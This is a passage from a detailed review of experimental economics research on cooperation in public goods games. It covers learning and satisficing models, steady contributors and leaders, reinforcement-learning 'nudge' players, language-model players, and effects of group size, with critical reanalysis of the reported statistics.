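- The Bush-Mosteller rule uses the student's own choices and payoffs.
- The Roth-Erev rule, another model of learning from payoffs, keeps a running score for each possible choice and makes choices with higher scores more likely. It has no aspiration level.

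The table gives the Akaike information criterion for each model. A closer fit lowers the value and extra parameters raise it, so lower values are better. Values can be negative, and they should be compared only within a column.

| | Public goods game, fixed membership | Public goods game, reshuffled membership | Prisoner's dilemma, fixed membership | Prisoner's dilemma, reshuffled membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
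| Plain conditional cooperation | 1,316 | 757 | 2,423 | 2,279 |
| Moody rule | 715 | −160 | 2,037 | 1,869 |
| Bush-Mosteller rule | 820 | −218 | 1,901 | 1,522 |
| Roth-Erev rule | 745 | −222 | 1,899 | 1,611 |

Both learning rules fitted better than plain conditional cooperation in all four columns, and better than the moody rule in three. The moody rule fitted best in the public goods game with fixed membership, where players have the most reason to respond to one another directly because they will meet again. The practical difference there was small, with a typical error of about 28 per cent of the endowment for the moody rule and about 30 per cent for the learning rules.

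The poor fit of plain conditional cooperation is weaker evidence for learning than it seems. That rule ignores the student's own previous contribution, which the other three all use in some form. Horita and colleagues also estimated a single set of parameters for all 100 students in each arrangement. If some students always gave a lot and others always gave little, a student's last contribution would help predict the next one even if nobody learned anything. A fairer comparison would have let each conditional cooperator have their own level of generosity.

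Reshuffling allows a more specific test, because the previous round's payoff came from one set of partners and the information on the screen was about another. Someone who learns only from payoffs should ignore what the new partners did before. In the reshuffled prisoner's dilemma, students did not cooperate more when more of their current partners had cooperated. Horita and colleagues give another explanation, that the students had no future interactions with these partners and so no reason to reciprocate. In the public goods game, contributions were still weakly correlated with what the current partners had contributed before. Some of that correlation could reflect the fall in everyone's contributions over the same 20 rounds.

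### An aspiration that every payoff satisfies

The fitted aspiration level causes more problems for the satisficing account. In both games and both arrangements, it was below the lowest payoff a student could receive. In the public goods game, that payoff is 10 yen, so according to the fitted model, even a student who contributes all 25 yen while nobody else contributes would be satisfied.

If every outcome is satisfactory, the two cases for dissatisfied players never arise, so each choice makes a similar choice more likely next time. The payoff affects only how much more likely. Contributions can still fall. For example, suppose a player has an expected contribution of 0.5 and an aspiration level of 0.3, which is below the minimum payoff of 0.4 in the worked example, and the player's partners contribute 0.3 on average. Giving 0.6 earns the player 1.00 and raises the expected contribution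 to 0.64, while giving 0.2 earns 1.24 and lowers it to 0.32. The decrease is larger than the increase because players earn more by keeping money.

This is a plausible description of how people learn, but it is hard to call it satisficing. Simon's seller has an aspiration level in a useful sense only because there are offers the seller would refuse. Horita and colleagues note that the fitted Bush-Mosteller rule works much like the Roth-Erev rule, which has no aspiration level. Their results therefore support learning from payoffs more than the mechanism in the simulations, where a contributor who has lost out becomes dissatisfied and gives less.

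Conditional cooperation and its moody variant mostly disappeared in simulations by Ezaki and colleagues when the aspiration level was below every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Horita and colleagues nevertheless report that simulations of their fitted models reproduced the patterns in their data. The threshold for counting a contribution as cooperative may partly explain this. Horita and colleagues classed students who gave half of their endowment or less as low contributors, but a learning rule with a lower threshold would treat some of those contributions as cooperative.

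The low value could also be a side effect of the method. Players who are satisfied with every result tend to keep giving a lot or keep giving little, so a model of such players will fit a population in which people consistently give different amounts. Fitting the rule to each student separately might have revealed aspirations that divide good results from bad ones, at least for some students, although 20 rounds per person would not have allowed very precise estimates.

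### Learning what pays

Other researchers agree that players learn from their payoffs but think that they are trying to earn more, not to reach a fixed standard. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several rules of behaviour in games that gave players different amounts of information. The rule that best explained individual behaviour was one in which players try to increase their own income. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the experimenters made the consequences of contributing clearer, which is hard to explain if conditional cooperation reflects a settled wish to match others.

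One rule of this kind is directional learning. A player who raises or lowers their contribution will move it in the same direction again if they earn more, and in the opposite direction if they earn less. Players compare each payoff with their previous one, so the standard changes from round to round.

Directional learners can easily draw the wrong lesson. In the four-player game, raising a contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 costs the player 0.12. If the others raise their average by more than 0.1 in the same round, the player earns more anyway and concludes that giving more was a good idea. Nax and Perc (2015) show in *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* that such mistakes can keep contributions well above zero. If enough players happen to start contributing together, all of them earn more than when nobody contributed, and they reinforce one another's error. With an MPCR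 of 0.4, three players are enough. The simulated players neither cared about other players nor knew they existed. Contributions were higher when players changed their behaviour in larger steps and when the MPCR was higher.

The evidence on directional learning is mixed. Ezaki and colleagues found no conditional cooperation among simulated directional learners over a broad range of settings. In the Hokkaido public goods game, directional learning fitted the data worse than all four other rules, including plain conditional cooperation. Horita and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Burton-Chellew, Nax and West mainly to different statistical methods. The 2015 study tested whether the direction of the last change in payoff helped to predict behaviour alongside other influences, whereas Horita and colleagues compared complete models. The direction of that change could therefore influence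 people's choices even if a model based on it alone fits them poorly.

### People who see only their payoffs

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that put people in the position of the simulated learners. In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) gave 236 participants 40 coins per round and let them put any number into a "black box", which would return coins according to a mathematical function with a random component. The participants were playing a public goods game in reshuffled groups of four, but they weren't told this and saw only what they put in and what they got back.

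When their payoff had fallen, participants were about 12 per cent less likely to repeat their last contribution. They also made larger and more variable changes, and were more likely to return to an earlier contribution if a change had gone badly. These tendencies appeared even in participants who knew the full rules and saw what others gave. Keeping a contribution while payoffs hold up and searching when they fall is close to Simon's idea of satisficing, except that the standard is last round's payoff instead of a fixed level. Nax and colleagues tested the tendencies separately and did not fit a complete model, so their results do not show how much of a player's behaviour the tendencies explain.

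Payoffs teach people less when other players' choices have a large effect on them. Burton-Chellew and West measured a player's influence as the share of the range of possible payoffs that depends on the player's own contribution:

influence = (1 − MPCR) / [(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (n − 1)]

In a group of three, a player's influence over their own payoff is 43 per cent with an MPCR of 0.4 but only 11 per cent with an MPCR of 0.8. In black-box games, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent of the endowment over 16 rounds with the lower MPCR, but ended at just over 50 per cent with the higher one. Across the ordinary games in the meta-analysis, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence.

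Burton-Chellew and West take this as evidence that players in ordinary games are learning too. The result fits that view well, but a higher MPCR also makes generosity cheaper and more useful to others, and Fallucchi and colleagues found that conditional cooperators respond to such incentives. Generosity cannot explain the black-box results, because the participants did not know that anyone else would benefit.

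Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the ordinary rules and varied only what people saw after each round. Participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4, and all knew they were playing with real people.

- Groups who saw only their own payoffs went from 49 to 18 per cent of the endowment, a fall of 3.6 percentage points per round.
- Groups who saw only the others' contributions went from 47 to 29 per cent, a fall of 1.9 points per round.
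- Groups who saw both reduced their contributions about as fast as those who saw only their payoffs.

Contributions fell by 1.5 points more per round when participants saw payoffs as well as contributions. Seeing payoffs should make no difference to players who understand the game, because they can calculate them from the contributions. The participants also played one round with computers before the main game and another after it. Their contributions in these rounds fell from 41 per cent to between 27 and 35 per cent, and fell most among those who had seen their payoffs. Disappointment with other people would give participants no reason to contribute less to computers.

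This is strong evidence that learning from payoffs speeds up the decline in contributions. It is less conclusive about the rest of the decline, because contributions also fell when players saw no payoffs, and a satisficing player then has nothing to learn from. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's groups who saw neither payoffs nor contributions, the decline was 0.9 points per round slower than in groups who saw only contributions. They call this effect of seeing others' contributions negligible. But only 21 groups saw neither, so the estimate was imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 2 points per round. Responding to others could therefore still account for a good part of the decline among people who see what others give.

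These experiments do not show whether people learn in order to earn as much as possible or stop when they earn enough. In an ordinary public goods game, both kinds of player will usually end up giving little, because giving little pays best and is also satisfactory. They differ more clearly when the MPCR is above 1, which makes contributing profitable. A maximiser should then learn to give everything, while a satisficer might keep half of the endowment and be satisfied. In ten such games with 255 participants, Burton-Chellew and West found that people began by giving 66 per cent and changed only slowly. They attribute this to the players' small influence over their own payoffs, which was never more than about 11 per cent. Satisficing would produce the same pattern, and nobody asked the participants what they would have considered good enough.

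## Whether one steady contributor can establish a norm

A single free rider can lower the contributions of three people who match what others give. By the same logic, one person who gives everything in every round should lead conditional cooperators to give more, and might in time make giving seem normal in the group.

How far contributions rise depends on how closely players match what they expect the others to give on average. Suppose a steady contributor gives all 20 tokens in every round of a four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4. The other three start at 8 tokens and expect each round to repeat the last. Exact matchers would give 12 tokens in the second round, 14.7 in the third and eventually 20. Conditional cooperators who respond like the average Zurich student, with free riders excluded from that average, would stay at just under 8. Without a steady contributor, a group of four such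 cooperators would level off at about 2.8.

The steady contributor would lose money in this second case, earning about 17 tokens per round while the other three earn about 30. In a group of four such conditional cooperators, everyone would earn about 22. For each extra token from the steady contributor, the others eventually add about 0.9 between them, but with an MPCR of 0.4 they would have to add 1.5 to make the extra token profitable. With an MPCR of 0.67, they would have to add only 0.5, so a steady contributor could profit if the others responded in the same way.

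### Steady contributors in human groups

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, studied steady contributors in four sets of games with groups of four. The first set, 35 six-round games, came from an experiment by Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman. In each round, players could keep 60 cents or give it up so that every member received 40 cents, an MPCR of 0.67. Nine groups had at least one member who gave every time. In the last four rounds, the other members gave 1.96 times on average, compared with 1.34 times in the remaining groups. The steady contributors earned $7.45, less than their partners ($8.08) but more than members of the remaining groups ($5.93).

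The second set came from a ten-round experiment by Isaac, Walker and Williams, in which 108 students could give any part of their endowment. Here Weber and Murnighan counted anyone who gave something in every round as a steady contributor. About a third of the students met this definition when the MPCR was 0.75, but only 9 per cent did when it was 0.3. The other members gave more in groups with a steady contributor than in groups without one, but only at the higher MPCR.

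These comparisons cannot show who influenced whom, because a conditional cooperator with generous partners may give in every round and look like a steady contributor. Weber and Murnighan therefore ran two experiments in which an assistant posed as a participant and gave in all 20 rounds. The payoffs were in the same proportions as in the first set of games, and everyone could see what each member had done in every round.

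Participants in groups with the assistant gave more often in both experiments. But Weber and Murnighan excluded a control group from the first experiment because one of its members had given in each of the first 18 rounds. In the second, five of the nine control groups had steady contributors, and they used only the other four as controls in the main comparison. The last column of the table counts the members of all these groups as controls.

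| Average number of times participants gave in the last 16 rounds | With the assistant | Controls without a steady contributor | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Second experiment | 11.1 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Leaving out control groups because they cooperated makes the assistant look more effective. When all the control groups are included, the difference shrinks from 2.6 to 1.2 contributions in the first experiment and from 7.1 to 2.2 in the second. The assistant probably still helped, but with only 14 groups in one experiment and 20 in the other, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

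Weber and Murnighan think the assistant changed what participants saw as the group's norm. After the game, participants rated four statements, including that giving was morally right and that they felt smart when they gave. Ratings were significantly higher with the assistant in the second experiment, but not in the first. In the combined data, the ratings statistically accounted for between 0.2 and 1.7 extra contributions per person. This is weak evidence for a norm, because people who have just given many times have a reason to say that giving was right, and two of the four statements are about how giving felt, not about what others do or approve of.

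The second experiment also varied how the instructions described the steady contributor. Participants gave 12.3 times on average when they believed this person was a PhD student and 9.7 times when they believed it was a part-time secretary. Every participant who played with the "secretary" ranked this person the least influential member of the group. Weber and Murnighan conclude that steady contributors can influence people without their noticing. But the average for all control groups was 8.9, so the "secretary" may have had little influence.

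### Leaders who give first

In experiments on leading by example, one member contributes before the others, who see the amount and then decide. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, studied 24 fixed groups of four students in Erfurt, half of them with a randomly chosen leader. They played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. In every round, the followers also guessed what the other followers would give. Their guesses fitted this rule:

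new belief = 0.01 + 0.373 × leader's contribution now + 0.519 × other followers' last average contribution + 0.087 × previous belief

Suppose a follower expected 10 tokens in the last round and the other followers gave 10. The follower now expects 9.8 if the leader gives 10, and 13.5 if the leader gives all 20. A generous leader raises expectations, but less than the other followers would if they raised their contributions by the same amount. Leaders have the most influence in the first round, before followers have seen one another's choices.

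Groups with a leader gave 9.64 tokens on average and groups without one gave 10.24, but the difference was not statistically significant. Followers contributed about 1.6 tokens less than their leader, and leaders reduced their own contributions over time. Gächter and Renner call the leader's position the "leader's curse".

Most experiments have been more favourable to leaders. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined the individual data from 11 studies with 369 groups, including the Erfurt groups. Having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the endowment, and the increase did not fade over the rounds. In a slightly larger set of studies, leaders gave about 60 per cent of their endowment and followers 48 per cent. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, similarly found that followers gave about 79 per cent of what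 the leader gave. Leaders earned less than their followers, but usually no less than the average player in a group without a leader.

Most people therefore follow a good example, but only partly. These leaders were free to give less when their followers disappointed them, so the experiments do not show how much a leader could achieve by giving everything throughout. They also can't show which pattern of giving would influence followers most.

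### A trained contributor among satisficing players

In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024), Kulkarni and Brunswicker had an artificial player search for the best contribution pattern. It played in a fixed group of four with three simulated satisficing players, who followed the Bush-Mosteller rule. Each player had one token per round for 25 rounds, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.4. The satisficing players had an aspiration level of 1 and treated their own contributions of 0.4 or more as cooperative.

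The fourth player used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest reward. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained two versions with different rewards. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the followers' contributions in a round, the rewards are

first version: a₁ + a₂ + a₃

second version: (number of followers who gave more than 0.5) / 4

For example, if the followers give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the first version receives a reward of 1.8 and the second receives 0.5. Neither reward depends on what the trained player earns, so the player is a planner that tries to make others contribute, however much this lowers its own earnings.

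Both versions learned to give considerably more than a satisficing player would have for about the first seven rounds, and then reduced their contributions. The followers' contributions began to rise from about the tenth round. After training, each version played 10,000 games with three satisficing players, and Kulkarni and Brunswicker compared these with 10,000 games among four satisficing players.

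| | Four satisficing players | First trained version | Second trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributions per game | 36.995 | 40.035 | 40.268 |
| Contribution per player per round | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reported increase in the total | | 8.22% | 8.85% |
| Share of contributions above 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.552 | 0.56 |
| Reported increase in this share | | 12.42% | 14.87% |

The second row is based on the assumption that the totals cover three players over 25 rounds, or 75 contributions. Kulkarni and Brunswicker do not state this, but both rewards count only the three followers. If so, the trained player raised the average contribution by about 0.04 tokens per round. The differences from the baseline are highly statistically significant, but with 10,000 games on each side even a tiny effect would be. The two trained versions did not differ significantly.

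The last figure in the table does not follow from the rounded shares, since an increase from 0.491 to 0.56 is about 14.1 per cent. An unrounded share of 0.564 would give 14.87 per cent, so the table probably omits the third decimal place.

Followers who began by giving little tended to give even less later, while others gave more and more, a difference that the average doesn't show. More followers increased their giving when the trained player was in the group.

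### Whether the simulated followers follow a norm

The simulation shows that early payoffs can keep satisficing players contributing, but not that these players respond to the trained player's example. Bush-Mosteller players respond only to their own payoffs, so an outside bonus of 0.4 would affect a follower in the same way as a token from the trained player. Kulkarni and Brunswicker nonetheless describe the result as a social norm that the trained player sets and the followers maintain.

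A payment of this kind also rewards followers who give little. The table below shows how a follower's expected contribution changes when the trained player gives 0.1 or 1 and the other two followers give 0.3 each, under the rule of Ezaki and colleagues and under the rule printed by Kulkarni and Brunswicker.

| Follower | Trained player gives | Follower's payoff | New expected contribution, original rule | New expected contribution, printed rule |
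|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected contribution 0.6, gave 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Expected contribution 0.6, gave 0.6 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expected contribution 0.2, gave 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Expected contribution 0.2, gave 0.1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Under either rule, generosity encourages high contributors to keep giving and low contributors to keep holding back. Kulkarni and Brunswicker say the trained player eased off because it could save its own tokens once the followers had taken over, but its rewards gave it no reason to save them. It may instead have learned that late generosity mostly reinforces low contributions.

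Kulkarni and Brunswicker do not report a comparison with a player who always gives everything, which would help to test this. Their only baseline is a group of four satisficing players. A steady contributor like the assistant in Weber and Murnighan's experiments might have done just as well as the trained player, or better. Without that comparison, the results do not show that the learned timing matters.

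In the table, the printed rule differs from the original by swapping two factors. When a low contributor is satisfied, the original rule lowers the expected contribution p by p × s, where s is the stimulus, while the printed rule lowers it by (1 − p) × s. The printed rule also swaps the factors for a dissatisfied low contributor. Low contributors' expected contributions therefore fall faster under the printed rule and can drop below zero. For example, if p is 0.1 and s is 0.4, p falls to −0.26. This may be only a misprint. But if the simulations used the printed rule, followers would have split into high and low contributors sooner, which could make early giving look more important than it is under the original rule.

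All the followers also had the same aspiration level, threshold and sensitivity to payoffs. Kulkarni and Brunswicker acknowledge that real groups include free riders and people who always cooperate. Real low contributors may be easier to influence than the simulated ones, since those in the Hokkaido experiment gave more, not less, after others had been generous. So the gain of 8 or 9 per cent is a poor guide to what the same pattern of giving would achieve among real people.

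### Altruists in a larger population

In a model by Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *Cooperation without punishment*, the followers do respond to what others do. All 100 members of a population play one public goods game together. Some are altruists, who always contribute. Each of the others has a threshold between 0 and 100, and tends to contribute if at least that many people did so in the previous round:

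probability of contributing = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × (number who contributed − threshold)])

Here a low β means a lot of noise. When β is zero, people choose at random with even odds, and when it is very large, they follow their thresholds exactly.

A few altruists can start a chain reaction. Suppose a group of 100 people has 20 altruists, the others' thresholds are evenly spread, and there is no noise. After a round in which only the altruists contribute, about a fifth of the others join in, which makes 36 contributors. The number then rises to 49, then 59, and eventually everyone contributes.

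But people can change their thresholds after each round. They compare their earnings with those of a randomly chosen member and may copy the threshold of someone who earned more. In this model, a free rider always earns 0.5 units more than a contributor. Without noise, contributors copy every free rider they meet, until only the altruists contribute. With β at 0.5, a contributor who meets a free rider copies them only about 56 per cent of the time, so free riding spreads more slowly.

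At this moderate level of noise, cooperation declined without altruists. It settled at about 65 per cent with 20 per cent altruists, and at about 80 per cent with 30 per cent altruists. The altruists did not all have to be steadfast. In one comparison with 30 per cent altruists and slightly more noise, cooperation fell only from 86 to 77 per cent when each altruist had a 50 per cent chance of joining in the copying after every round.

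One steady contributor in a group of four is 25 per cent of the group, which is within this range. However, Battu and Rahwan warn that their mechanism may not work in small groups, where people can see more clearly that free riders earn more. Their mechanism also depends on people being bad at copying success, whereas Kulkarni and Brunswicker's trained player works by making cooperation more rewarding. A few generous players therefore help for different reasons in the two models, and the agreement between the models is not strong evidence for either.

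### Language-model players

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested steady contributors, this time among large language models. Groups of ten played ten rounds with an MPCR of 0.3, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. Without steady contributors, the players began by giving about 55 per cent of their tokens, and contributions fell by about 3 percentage points per round. With one program that always gave everything, contributions barely fell, and with two they rose slightly. The language models then played a single round with nine strangers. Those that had played with steady contributors generally gave no more than the rest, except that GPT-4.1 gave more if it had played with two steady contributors and had seen every player's contributions.

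Newer models also respond to their partners, but not always by giving more when those partners are generous. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a different game, in which six players must reach a joint target or risk losing their savings. When partners followed fixed rules, their behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in four models' contributions. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 8.5 of its 40 units when its partners gave nothing, but only 4.5 when they gave as much as they could. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, giving about 8 units in the first case and 15 in the second. Giving less when partners are generous makes sense in this game, because contributions beyond the target are wasted. In an ordinary public goods game every token benefits the group, so the models might respond differently there.

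## Contributions in fixed groups of different sizes

One person who always gives makes up a quarter of a group of four but only a fortieth of a group of forty, so results from small groups may not hold in large ones. Experimenters have compared groups of 2 to 100 people in which everybody knew the number of members. Some found that larger groups gave more, some that they gave less, and some found no difference. Zelmer's meta-analysis found a small positive effect of group size, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters kept constant when they added members.

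### What has to change when a group grows

An experimenter who adds players cannot keep both the MPCR and the multiplier constant. The table starts from a four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6 and shows what happens in larger groups.

| | 4 players | 8 players, same multiplier | 40 players, same multiplier | 8 players, same MPCR | 40 players, same MPCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |
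| MPCR | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Net cost of giving one token | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain to each other member | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gain to all other members together | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.56 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| Payoff if everyone gives one token | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |

With a constant multiplier, full cooperation earns each member the same amount whatever the group's size, but contributing costs the individual more in a larger group. If the MPCR is constant instead, the cost of contributing doesn't change with size, and larger groups have far more to gain from cooperating. Both situations exist outside the laboratory. Forty people who share a cash prize each get a tenth of what four would get, whereas a street lamp shines as brightly for forty households as for four.

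### Experiments with a constant MPCR

Isaac and Walker used groups of 4 and 10, with an MPCR of 0.3 or 0.75 at each size. They found no statistical support for an effect of group size alone. However, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) reanalysed the data for *Cooperation in Small Groups* and found that the groups of ten gave significantly more than the groups of four at the lower MPCR.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) studied much larger groups in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* by giving students several days to log on and make each decision. Most of the 1,908 participants earned course credit instead of cash. At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 gave about twice as much as groups of four. At 0.75, group size made no noticeable difference. In groups of 40 and 100, changing the MPCR between these two values had no effect either.

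A student who missed a round counted as having given nothing. In the later rounds, 35 to 45 per cent of students in the groups of 100 missed their turn, compared with up to 60 per cent in groups of four with the lower MPCR. Attendance therefore accounts for part of the difference between small and large groups, although some students may have stayed away because they had decided not to give. Isaac and colleagues also ran three ordinary cash sessions with groups of 40, linking laboratories in Indiana and Arizona. Contributions in these sessions were even higher than in the version for course credit, so the unusual procedure does not explain why large groups gave so much.

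Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had missed a negative effect of group size because they rarely included groups of fewer than four. They had 364 students in Nottingham play ten rounds in fixed groups. The groups had four or eight members when the MPCR was 0.3, and two, three, four or eight when it was 0.75. Groups of eight again gave more than groups of four at the low MPCR, but they gave less at the high MPCR, where pairs gave the most.

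In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) studied groups of up to 100 in which a single contribution made almost no difference to anyone. They found that these groups could provide a public good in much the same way as small groups with a far higher MPCR. The table gives average contributions as a share of the endowment, with the number of players in brackets. The figures for Weimann and colleagues come from a 2012 version of their paper.

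| Experiment | MPCR | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 13% (4), 29% (10) |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 50% (4), 46% (10) |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 18% (4), 26% (10), 44% (40), 40% (100) |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 43% (4), 44% (10), 39% (40), 38% (100) |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 | 11% (4), 23% (8) |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 72% (2), 55% (3), 65% (4), 49% (8) |
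| Weimann and colleagues | 0.02 | 11% (60), 13% (100) |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.04 | 20% (60), 23% (100) |

Adding members raised contributions mainly where they had been low. Even there, changing the MPCR could have a much larger effect. In the groups of 60 and 100, doubling the MPCR nearly doubled contributions, while going from 60 to 100 members raised them by only two or three percentage points.

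In the Nottingham games with an MPCR of 0.3, groups of eight gave more from the start (52 per cent in the first round, compared with 40 per cent in groups of four), and both sizes ended near zero. With an MPCR of 0.75, all four sizes started between 71 and 77 per cent and diverged later. Pairs kept up their contributions until the last round, while groups of eight declined fastest. The evidence is strongest for the difference between pairs and groups of eight. The difference between groups of four and eight was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the dip at three players may be due to chance.

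### One-shot games and a limit on the public good

Cooperation cannot decline over rounds in a one-shot game. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015), Americans decided online how much of 10 cents to contribute, with an MPCR of 0.5. The 66 people in groups of 40 gave significantly more than the 62 people in groups of four.

*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) found no such increase with a larger sample and an MPCR of 0.4. Participants gave 13.6 of 20 tokens in groups of four, 14.1 in groups of 20 and 13.2 in groups of 40. Contributions were already high in the small groups, which left less room for an increase. The stakes were also tiny. Each token gave a 0.05 per cent chance of winning two dollars, so the whole endowment had an expected value of two cents.

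Many public goods have a limit beyond which further contributions add no benefit. For example, a hospital that needs blood for 50 patients gains nothing from more donations once it has enough. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, built such a limit into an online experiment. Cooperating cost 10 points and earned every group member 5 points (an MPCR of 0.5), but only until 10 people, or 20 in another version, had cooperated. An earlier experiment with a limit of 10 had found the most cooperation in groups of 15. Pereda and colleagues wanted to know whether a higher limit would change the group size at which cooperation was highest.

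They found that cooperation rose with group size, without a peak. The odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of five, and the limit made no difference. But only about a fifth of participants cooperated in groups of 30, or roughly six people per group, so most groups of that size would never have reached either limit.

This experiment was unusual because the same 107 people made decisions at every group size. About half of them never cooperated and nearly a tenth always did, so the trend came from a minority. The order of the sessions offers a serious alternative explanation for the trend. They took place every two weeks, beginning with groups of 40 and ending with groups of five. Participants learned nothing about the results until the end, but their willingness to cooperate could still have faded over the months, and this would have looked like an effect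 of smaller groups.

### Experiments with a constant multiplier

Two of Isaac and Walker's four combinations of group size and MPCR have a multiplier of 3: four players with an MPCR of 0.75 and ten players with an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions averaged 50 per cent in the groups of four and 29 per cent in the groups of ten. This was the clearest disadvantage of size in their results, and it occurred when the return to each individual fell as the group grew. But the disadvantage can vanish if the multiplier is very high. Isaac and colleagues recorded average contributions of about 40 per cent both in groups of forty with an MPCR of 0.75 and in groups of a hundred with an MPCR of 0.3, where the multiplier is 30.

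In *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015) compared both ways of enlarging a group in one experiment. They recruited 390 Americans online to play 31 rounds in 99 fixed groups of two or five. Each player either kept or contributed 100 points. The researchers started with two versions of the two-player game and added three players, keeping either the multiplier or the MPCR constant.

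| | Pairs | Five players, same multiplier | Five players, same MPCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-benefit game: multiplier and MPCR | 1.2 and 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.24 | 3 and 0.6 |
| Share of choices to contribute | 35% | 16% | 60% |
| High-benefit game: multiplier and MPCR | 1.6 and 0.8 | 1.6 and 0.32 | 4 and 0.8 |
| Share of choices to contribute | 63% | 24% | 61% |

Adding three players thus lowered or raised cooperation, depending on the payoffs. (The paper twice describes the five-player groups with a constant multiplier as the more cooperative ones, but its averages show the opposite.) Some of the differences are uncertain because each condition had only about 15 groups. The fall from 35 to 16 per cent was just short of the usual level of statistical significance.

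Groups also differed in how they recovered from low contributions. Shank and colleagues looked at five-player groups after the first round in which at most one member had contributed. In the next round, an average of about 0.7 members contributed where the MPCR was low, compared with 1.7 at an MPCR of 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.8. A high MPCR apparently makes it easier for a group to start contributing again.

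In the one-shot games of Wu and colleagues, which kept the multiplier at 1.6, contributions changed less regularly with group size. They fell from 13.6 tokens in groups of four to 11.0 in groups of 20, but were 12.7 in groups of 40, not significantly different from groups of four. The researchers found the same pattern among 1,132 new participants who could give only everything or nothing, although some of them could be punished or had a reputation to protect. A contributor loses 0.92 of each token given in a group of 20 and 0.96 in a group of 40, so payoffs cannot explain why contributions were higher in groups of 40. Wu and colleagues suggest that less cooperative people may have been more likely to drop out when assigned to a group of 40, but they had no data to check this.

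Participants in groups of 20 expected the others to give 9.6 tokens, compared with 11.5 in groups of four. They also contributed 2.6 tokens less, and their lower expectations statistically accounted for about 1.1 tokens of that difference. Conditional cooperators would give less when they expect less from others, but participants stated their expectations after contributing, and some may have adjusted them to justify their contributions.

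### When costs and total benefits stay the same

In the public goods game, contributors get back part of their own contribution, and this part shrinks as the group grows. If they get nothing back, an experimenter can keep both the cost of giving and the total gain to others constant across group sizes. Game theorists call this version an n-person prisoner's dilemma.

Barcelo and Capraro let participants pay 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other members to share, whatever the group's size. In a pair, the other player received all 30 cents, while in a group of 11 each of the others received three cents. Cooperation was lower in the larger groups, but the difference was only just significant.

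Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found a much larger drop in indefinitely repeated games, which have no known last round. In their basic version, cooperating cost a player 4 points and gave the others a total of 8. Each player earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if nobody did, whatever the group size. Players could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at random, after a minute on average. The participants played 21 games in groups of two to nine.

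When players could only cooperate or defect, the average cooperation rate was 57 per cent in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three, but did not rise in groups of four or more.

When a game has no known end, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even among selfish players, because defecting now may cost them the others' cooperation later. A player who is sure that everyone else follows the GRIM strategy, cooperating until somebody defects, has the same reason to cooperate at every group size in this experiment. But one defector is enough to set off GRIM, so a player in a large group has to trust more people at once. Suppose each of the others independently follows GRIM with probability p and otherwise always defects. In the basic version, following GRIM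 is then worthwhile if

p ≥ [(1 − δ) / δ]^(1/(n − 1))

Here δ is the chance that the game continues from one moment to the next. In the experiment δ was 0.9983, so p has to be at least 0.002 in a pair, 0.12 in a group of four and 0.45 in a group of nine.

This explanation is persuasive because the payoffs gave players no other strategic reason to treat a larger group differently. But each member of a larger group received a smaller benefit from any one cooperator, which could matter to people who like to repay kindness. Players in pairs also knew who had defected, while in larger groups the screen showed only the proportion who had cooperated.

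The result applies less directly to the usual public goods game, in which players can give intermediate amounts. Other participants in the experiment could choose any level of cooperation from none to full, and they cooperated far less. The option of partial cooperation seems to have made conflict worse, although Martínez-Martínez and Normann had thought it might help players build cooperation gradually.

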